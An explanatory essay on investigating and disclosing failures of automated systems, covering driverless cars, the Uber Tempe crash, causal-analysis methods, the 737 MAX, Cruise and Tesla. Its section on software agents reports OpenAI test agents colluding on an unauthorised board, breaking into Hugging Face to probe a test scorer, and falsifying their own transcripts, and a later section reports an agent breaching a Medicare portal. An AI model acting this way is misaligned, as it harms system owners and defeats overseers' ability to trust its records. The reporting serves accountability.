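Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that a driverless car blocked an ambulance in Austin until a police officer drove it out of the way. Other driverless cars blocked fire stations or missed hand signals. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo car that drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint.

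On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that others could clear debris when a Waymo car tried to get past them. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. The software had apparently not recognised the row of patrol cars as an order to stay back, and the officers couldn't tell from the car's movements whether it was about to go through. They had no contact with the company, so one of them swerved his patrol car into the gap. A human driver would probably have understood a raised hand, and the officers would have known from her face that she had.

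A pedestrian can easily predict what a stationary taxi will do, but the taxi may be in a fire crew's way. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out in the interview with Stillman that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to drive vehicles away. Crews need quick answers to a few practical questions.

| What the crew needs to know | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Is the car driverless? | A marker lamp that they can see from a distance |
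| Is anybody inside? | The company's remote staff, though the crew should still look, because a camera could miss a child lying on a seat |
| Will it move off while we are working next to it? | A light that shows the car is immobilised, and a way for the crew to keep it so |
| How do we get it out of the way? | Short instructions on the door, and a control that lets an officer drive or roll the car |
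| Who can give it a command, and how soon? | An emergency telephone line to somebody with authority over that particular car |

The question about moving off matters most for the crew's safety. A car that has waited for five minutes may set off as soon as its software finds a clear path, and a paramedic kneeling beside it would have no warning. Remote staff should therefore have to get the crew's agreement before releasing a car at an emergency scene.

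Moving the car may also become harder. The officer in Austin could drive the car away because it had a steering wheel and pedals. Stillman reports that Tesla aims to deploy its Cybercab without traditional human controls, and that NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. A crew that meets such a car will depend on the company's remote staff or on another way to move it that the manufacturer has provided.

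A telephone line helps with a taxi already at a fire, but not with those on the way. A taxi 500 metres away, travelling at 12 metres per second, arrives in about 42 seconds, before anyone could explain the situation by telephone. The dispatch centre would have to send the boundaries of the closed area to the company's computers automatically, and the taxis would have to treat that area as outside their operating domain. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require emergency hotlines, exclusion zones of this kind and procedures for coordination.

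Nobody yet has a good account of what emergency crews find most difficult. In Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS*, Linda Lim, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, invites emergency workers across the United States to describe their encounters with autonomous vehicles. The survey is also open to those who have never encountered one on a call. Their answers would be useful in a different way, because a firefighter who has never dealt with a driverless taxi most needs to understand it at first sight.

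## Finding out why an incident happened

An accident investigator has months to work out what a driverless taxi did, while pedestrians and operators often have only seconds. But she has to rely on whatever the taxi and the people around it recorded. Suppose the van at the crossing had run into the back of the taxi. The van driver says the taxi stopped for no reason. The passenger was looking at her phone, and the woman at the kerb has gone home.

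### The investigator's procedure

The investigator first preserves the data. Recorders overwrite old recordings, a restart can clear a computer's memory, and an update can replace the software that was driving. The company should therefore lock the recording as soon as the taxi detects an impact. It should also copy the control room's logs and compute a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone can check later whether it has changed.

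She then builds a timeline from all the sources, which works only if their clocks agree. Suppose the remote operator pressed "pull over" one second before the taxi braked, but the control room's clock runs two seconds ahead of the taxi's. The logs will show the command one second after the braking, so the operator will seem to have reacted to a stop that the command may have caused.

Next, the investigator feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software. If the software brakes at the same moment, she can examine it step by step. If it doesn't, either her records are incomplete or the software behaves differently from run to run, and she has to find out which before she trusts any further test.

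With a working replay, the investigator goes backwards from the collision to find the decision that mattered, asking at each point what else the taxi could have done. By the time it braked, hard braking may have been its only safe option. But if it detected the woman two seconds before braking and kept its speed, the decision to keep its speed is the one to investigate.

She tests this idea in simulation by changing one thing at a time, such as when the taxi starts to brake. Once the simulated taxi behaves differently, the van's recorded movements are less useful, because the real driver would have responded to the change. She therefore has to simulate a range of plausible reactions and report how many of them end in a crash.

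An investigator separates design, operating and organisational causes. Software that brakes too late is a design cause. A camera that a technician fitted at the wrong angle is an operating cause. A manager's decision to postpone the repair after five reports of late braking is an organisational cause. One crash can have all three, and retraining the technician would leave the other two in place.

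An event recorder is a device or log that stores what a system sensed, decided and did. The table gives more detail than the investigator levels in IEEE 7001 about what the recorder and the company's files should contain.

| Step | What to store | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the data | A recording that starts well before the event, on storage that survives a crash and that the driving software can't erase | The early part of the event, and confidence that the records are genuine |
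| Build a timeline | The time of every detection, decision, command and alert, from a shared clock | The order of events, and therefore which of them could have caused which |
| Replay the situation | Raw sensor data, the map, the software version and its settings | A way to check whether the software would do the same again |
| Identify the decision | Each object's classification and predicted path, the actions considered, and the rules that excluded them | The reasons for the taxi's movements |
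| Test alternatives | The positions and speeds of everyone nearby, and the grip of the road | A realistic starting point for the simulation |
| Separate the causes | The operator's screen, commands and direction of gaze, plus records of training, staffing and risk assessments | Every cause outside the software |

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, was running experimental self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records. Uber also gave investigators a playback of the sensor data when they asked for it.

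| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
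| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, in its path |

The car's sensors detected her early enough for it to stop, but the system failed to predict where she would go. When they detected her, the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At the hardest braking Uber allowed, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop.

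Software usually needs an object's earlier positions to predict its path, because its speed can't be calculated from one position. If a woman is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres, she is approaching it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in a little over three seconds. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly had to start again. It then assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

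At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer steer around the woman. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the design permitted hard braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at 39 mph.

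A rough calculation shows how much the suppressed braking mattered. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at a steady rate a over a distance d from a speed v, its speed at impact would have been

√(v² − 2ad)

At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, this comes to about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit, even if the car had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. An investigator who tested only the one-second delay would conclude that it hardly mattered, because the limit on build-up would still have kept the car from slowing much in time.

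Volvo simulated the crash with the car's own automatic emergency braking turned on. The Uber system turned this braking off whenever it was driving, because both companies thought the two sets of radars would probably interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo ran 20 simulations, varying the woman's speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the result doesn't mean she would have had an 85% chance of escaping.

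According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that in a simulation of the crash, its revised software began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. By then its engineers knew this crash in detail, so the result doesn't show how the new software would handle a different one.

The human operator was supposed to step in when the software failed. A camera facing her recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before impact and looking up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction in the previous 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that her own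 phone had distracted her, and Fortune reports that she was watching a video on it.

The forward-facing video could have misled the investigators. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for a human driver. Investigators went to the site at the same time of night and found that people could see much further than the video suggested. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

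Volvo's standard recorders would not have been enough for this reconstruction. They kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and the module that normally records Volvo's safety systems stored nothing about those systems because they were off. The investigators relied on Uber's log to learn what the software had decided, although Uber was under investigation. They could check part of that log because Volvo's recorders had independently stored the same movements of the car.

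An explanation of how the software recognised objects would have added little. A heat map might have shown which laser reflections made the woman look like a bicycle, but not that the software discarded her earlier positions, waited a second before braking or turned off Volvo's automatic braking, because engineers had made those choices elsewhere in the design. It would also have left out the operator's phone use and the company's staffing. Fortune reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

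The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Putting the operator first is debatable. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people can't keep their attention on an uneventful display for long. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that gives someone this job should expect their attention to lapse and plan for it.

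### When removing one fault changes nothing

The usual way to identify a cause is to ask whether the event would still have happened without it. This is the but-for test. The operator's distraction passes it, since the crash probably would not have happened if she had been watching. Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's emergency braking probably passes it too.

The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the incident. Suppose the taxi's software mistakes a photograph on a bus for a person and, at the same moment, mistakes a shadow for another person. The taxi brakes hard, and the van behind runs into it. Either mistake alone would have made the taxi brake that hard. If the investigator removes only the photograph or only the shadow from the simulation, the taxi still brakes for the other one. The test therefore gives the absurd result that neither mistake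 caused the crash.

Actual causality is a mathematical theory of what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. It deals with this problem by looking at faults in combination. Removing the photograph and the shadow together prevents the crash, and the photograph is an essential part of that combination, because removing the shadow alone isn't enough. The theory therefore counts each mistake as a cause. It also measures the responsibility of each one:

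responsibility = 1/k

Here k is the number of items in the smallest combination that includes the fault and whose removal changes the outcome, counting only combinations in which every item is needed for that change. The photograph and the shadow each get 1/2, while a fault whose removal alone would have prevented the crash gets 1.

The theory also covers backup causes that never took effect. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Only her rock is the cause, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

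The same thing could happen in a taxi with a dirty camera and a broken brake controller that doesn't respond to commands. If the dirty camera prevents the software from detecting a pedestrian, the software never sends a braking command, so the controller's fault has no effect. The camera caused the crash, but the taxi would have crashed even with a clean one, so the company has to fix both. An investigator can establish that the camera was the cause only if the recorder stores braking commands separately from the car's deceleration.

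### The King's College London search

In June 2026, Elimelech and colleagues published a method for applying this theory to a crash. They tested it on a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the method looks for a small set of obstacles that would still cause the same crash if all the others were removed. They call this set a sufficient explanation. It can include only obstacles that the car's sensor had observed, and a crash counts as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle.

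The obvious method is to try every combination. With n observed obstacles there are 2ⁿ of them, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles, and each needs its own simulation run. The researchers' faster method has four steps:

1. Remove obstacles at random, for example 200 times, and record which removals change the crash.
2. Use the smallest of those removals to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
3. Start from an empty track and add the obstacles in order of responsibility until the car crashes as before.
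4. Try every combination of the obstacles added so far, to find the smallest one that still causes the crash.

Step 4 is optional. The researchers compared the methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation, when step 1 uses 200 runs.

| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 1 to 4 |
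|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 205 (5) | 237 (2) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 206 (6) | 342 (2.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 207 (7) | 335 (3) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 207 (7.5) | 399 (3) |

With all four steps, the method found an explanation of the smallest possible size for every crash. It saved work only on the more crowded tracks, and with six or nine obstacles it was slower than trying every combination. With 15 obstacles, the full method took about a third as many runs as trying every combination. The fastest version, with 100 runs in step 1 and no step 4, took about a tenth as many runs as trying every combination, but its explanations contained 9.5 obstacles instead of three. These published totals don't support the team's claim, reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, that the search needs "orders of magnitude" less computation.

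These explanations help engineers reproduce a crash, but not necessarily prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example from the same simulator. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but it still happens without obstacle 3 because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. The researchers call such a set a necessary explanation, and in October 2026 they published a method of searching for these sets too. They don't count the obstacle that the car hit, since removing it would prevent the crash but nobody would learn anything from that.

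They tested the new search in two driving simulators with 15 to 19 obstacles. It needed fewer runs than trying combinations in order of size, but the savings varied widely. One set of crashes took 97 runs instead of 447, while another took 324 instead of 340. They then moved only the obstacles in the necessary explanation until the car drove past safely. In almost every setting, this produced a safe scene closer to the original crash than two other methods did. Another paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026), extends the approach to inputs that vary continuously instead of being present or absent.

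All these results come from simulation. The June experiments used a single track shape, and the method assumes that the same scene always produces the same drive. Someone investigating a real crash would first need a replay accurate enough to reproduce it. The method also ignores the order of events, apart from excluding obstacles that the car never observed. It identifies the objects that mattered but doesn't show how the neural network responded to them.

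For the Uber crash, a search like this might return only the woman and her bicycle. An investigator would learn more by applying it to features of the system, such as the discarded positions, the braking delay, Volvo's disabled brakes and the distracted operator. Changing either of the last two would probably have prevented the collision, so each would have a responsibility of 1. The theory can show that both were causes, but calling one the probable cause and the other a contributing cause depends on a judgement about what the company and the operator should have done.

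### Investigating software agents

Software agents can leave far more records than a car, but they may be able to tamper with those records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate the agents' behaviour, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents what they found during six days at OpenAI.

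The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

These records had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. To check how complete the collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But parts of many transcripts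 were missing, often because the agents' computing environments had reset, so the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of that activity.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

Unlike the Uber investigators, the researchers had to deal with tampered records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified entries, so the record of a command or its result didn't match what had happened. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board in any important way, but they could not be sure, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it before OpenAI copied the data. A company that tests such agents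 should send the agents' logs to storage that no agent can reach.

The technology news site The Decoder wrote in July that, according to OpenAI, the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the cybersecurity test. METR later concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that learning about the scorer was the reason agents gave most often, in their written reasoning, for joining the attack. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared computing resources and login details.

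The written reasoning also explains why the agents kept working on the scorer for days, even though within hours they had found a way to produce the answers that the test required. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check. This mistaken expectation would not have been visible in a log of actions alone.

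As the experiments on driving models showed, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action. In this incident, the agents' behaviour supports their written reasoning. In the day or two before the attack, most of the communication on the board was about ways to trick the scorer. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while trying to disguise their actions. A stronger test would be to tell new copies of the same model that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether they still join an attack. METR could not run such a test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

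METR was also cautious because its researchers could not read all the transcripts themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse them, and those agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no case of an AI analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. It says it understands this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

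The investigation covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, almost entirely for the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. METR's job did not include judging the safeguards or OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

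The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. In the Hugging Face case, METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

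## Organisational obstacles and what the public is told

Often someone inside an organisation knows why a system acted as it did, or could find out within days, but the person who needs the explanation never gets it. If the van had hit the taxi at the crossing, the taxi company's engineers might have understood the hard stop within an hour, but the van driver might still have spent a year trying to find out the reason for it.

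### Commercial pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had not told pilots of the 737 MAX about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated function that could push the aircraft's nose down without their command. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff after an 18-month investigation, describes how false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

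The committee's staff found that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to downplay the function, and that someone had removed references to it from the material given to pilots. Boeing also wanted experienced 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, which cost airlines money. A full description of MCAS might have led regulators to require those sessions, so Boeing had a financial reason not to provide one. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

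Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020, and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required it before pilots could fly the MAX again. A manufacturer can't save money by omitting an explanation of MCAS if pilots have to practise with it anyway. A written notice is a weaker remedy than training. Boeing told airlines about MCAS between the two crashes, but the captain of the second aircraft had reportedly never trained on his airline's MAX simulator.

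### Knowledge split between people and companies

The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches to cut the electrical power to the tail surface that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches that had solved the problem. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. One more line in the log about the switches would have been useful to them, even without an explanation of MCAS.

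Knowledge about a driverless taxi is spread among even more people. One company may build the car, another the cameras, a third the driving software, and a fourth may run the fleet. Each can assume that another will report a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the American rule on crash reporting, therefore makes vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators independently responsible for reporting a crash or making sure that another company has. A company with materially different information has to file its own report.

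A company's duty to report a crash begins only when it has notice of the crash, though a news story or a customer's unverified complaint is enough. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford collected data from cars to evaluate its BlueCruise driver assistance, but had not designed the programme to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to look for crashes, which would remove the advantage of not looking.

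### Regulators without enough experts

A regulator can only ask for a missing explanation if its staff know enough to notice that it is missing. The people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer, so the FAA lets some of them carry out certification work on its behalf. This helps with the shortage of expertise, but those employees then answer to both the manufacturer and the FAA. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that the arrangement had compromised oversight. It also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, and in those cases hiring more experts wouldn't have helped.

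In December 2020, Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees do the FAA's work, but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also barred the manufacturers' managers from interfering with those employees.

### Fear of blame at Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. A driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her too and dragged her while pulling over. Cruise staff met the mayor's office, the California DMV and NHTSA the next day. Cruise later acknowledged that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some who briefed the officials.

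Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), a poor internet connection repeatedly froze the video, and the staff said nothing about what the officials probably couldn't see. The company also gave journalists an incomplete video, Fortune (2024) reports.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, but it criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the firm's criticisms are more persuasive than its finding about intent. According to IoT World Today, the firm attributed Cruise's approach to its leaders' fixation on correcting media reports that blamed the accident on their car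 rather than on a Nissan driven by a human. The leaders were right that the Nissan caused the first collision, but that did not explain why the driverless car kept moving after the second.

Self Drive News reports that California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose information. A judge at the state's utilities regulator later directed the company to file the law firm's findings, and Cruise (2024) told the regulator that it had made them public. These measures made withholding information worse for the company than disclosing it, at least after the event.

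Companies also fear what an explanation could cost them in court. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a verdict over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using driver assistance killed a 22-year-old woman. A lawyer aware of that verdict may advise engineers not to write down their theories about the next crash. To reduce this fear, American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. Companies can then help investigators without having those conclusions used against them in such suits, but an injured person has to prove the cause again.

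### Trade secrecy and Tesla's redacted reports

In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. The filings show driver assistance as engaged and the cars' speed as 0 mph. Tesla had redacted the account of each crash, the software version, and whether the car was within its operating domain.

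The unredacted fields do not establish that the software stopped the cars. NHTSA's order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, or if somebody only tried to turn it on. The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, the driver might have braked, or the car might have stopped because the driver had become unresponsive. Each possibility calls for a different response from Tesla, regulators and other owners. A reader would look to the account of the crash to find out which one happened.

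In a different investigation, a Tesla lawyer argued for secrecy in the company's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). She said rivals could use the material to improve their own cars and investigations, and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. She asked for permanent confidentiality. Engadget reports that Tesla also argued in court that competitors could use the version numbers to work out how well each release performs.

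NHTSA has tried to limit confidentiality claims. Its order lets companies request confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version, the operating domain and the account of what happened. Tesla redacted all three, and The Washington Post sued for access. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge found that the versions and accounts qualified as confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively. The judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm from releasing the operating-domain data.

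Companies can also keep longer answers confidential. Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire reply to NHTSA, so the public investigation file contains no version of it. The file instead contains a one-paragraph memo, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), which NHTSA added in August 2025.

### Updates that outsiders can't trace

The same investigation concerned crashes in poor visibility and covered about 2.4 million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected fault was that the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated and did not warn the driver properly. Tesla had since updated the detection software. NHTSA (2026) moved the case to a more detailed stage in March, 17 months after opening it. At that point it still planned to gather information on which cars had received the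 update and which were compatible with it.

This affects everybody who relies on past behaviour to predict what a car will do. Two cars that look identical may respond differently to the same fog because they run different software, and neither the buyer of a used car nor a police officer at a crash can tell from the outside which software a car has. The version number would help, but Tesla treats it as a trade secret in crash reports.

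Recall reports are the best remedy so far. Waymo's report on the school buses said when the faulty release went out, what it changed and when the company corrected it. But companies file these reports only for safety defects, so an ordinary update can change how a car brakes without any such public record.

### Security limits and the Medicare portal

A warning about a security hole can also help attackers, so organisations restrict who hears about it. They may then fail to tell people who need to know. Australia's government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about one such case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events.

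| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff document the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public. |
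| 11 September, 2.12pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists. |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then took another 29 days to tell the portal's owner, Services Australia, which was a failure of disclosure. Security can't justify that delay, because Services Australia was the organisation that had to fix the vulnerability. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered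 the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. The message was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for routine tip-offs, so someone skimming it could easily have missed that an AI agent had already been inside the server. It didn't directly reach Services Australia's security centre, which operates around the clock.

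The usual remedy is to disclose in stages. A company immediately and privately tells the owner of the system about the flaw, then tells the public once attackers can no longer exploit it. The later part of the Medicare case roughly followed this order. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. At the hearing, Kwon said it was better to inform people even with partial information. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A legal deadline seems safer than a promise, because under a promise the company decides when it has enough facts to disclose.

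### What the public can find out now

Whether the public would learn about the taxi's stop at the crossing depends mainly on whether there was a collision. If the van had hit the taxi, NHTSA's order would require the company to report the crash within five days of learning that somebody had gone to hospital, an airbag had opened or either vehicle had needed a tow. If the only result was bumper damage costing more than $1,000, the report would be due by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

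No report is due because the van stopped in time, and under the order only physical impacts count as crashes. For the same reason, cars can drive past stopped school buses without triggering a crash report.

| Public source | What it can tell a reader | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash reports | When and where a crash happened, who was hurt, and whether automation was engaged | Near misses, miles driven, and any redacted fields |
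| Company safety data | Crash rates, if the company publishes its mileage | Whatever the company chooses not to measure or publish |
| Recall reports | The defect, the vehicles affected and the repair | Faults that nobody has yet classed as safety defects |
| Regulators' investigation files | Complaints, suspected faults and official questions | Answers that the company marks confidential |
| Accident investigation reports | A detailed cause, with evidence | The great majority of crashes, which nobody investigates in this depth |

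Investigators can connect complaints that would otherwise look isolated. In one investigation, NHTSA combined 18 complaints and a media report about Teslas at red lights with six mandatory crash reports. Some drivers alleged that the system gave no warning of what it was about to do at the light. That information could help other owners, although each complaint is only one driver's account.

Detailed investigations take longer than preliminary reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary facts about a crash in Texas within a month (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026), but took 20 months to publish its report on the Uber crash.

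Raw counts of crash reports mislead. NHTSA warns that one crash may appear more than once in its charts. The charts also leave out cases where the company did not specify the type of automation. The journalist Noah Washington counted 697 reported incidents from Waymo and 18 from Tesla's automated driving system, but Waymo had driven far more miles.

Fortune (2026) calculates that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers of its cars is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far. With only 14 crashes, the 95% range for the robotaxis is about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the two figures may count different things. Companies have to report some very small bumps by driverless cars, as well as crashes that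 other drivers caused. Readers can't correct for this without knowing what happened in each crash.

### How much companies should disclose

Tesla's argument that disclosure helps competitors has some merit. A company that spends heavily to find out why its cars fail in fog may spend less next time if its rivals can read the answer for free. That is a good reason to protect detailed explanations of how the software works, but a much weaker reason to withhold a plain account of a crash. By Washington's count, Waymo had published full explanations for all 697 of its incidents, and the company has continued to expand.

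Protecting the brand isn't a good reason for secrecy, because a fair description of a dangerous failure should damage a brand. Privacy doesn't justify withholding whole documents either. Tesla's lawyer argued that the company's entire submission should be protected partly because it contained a full vehicle identification number, which could identify a person, but NHTSA could black out the number.

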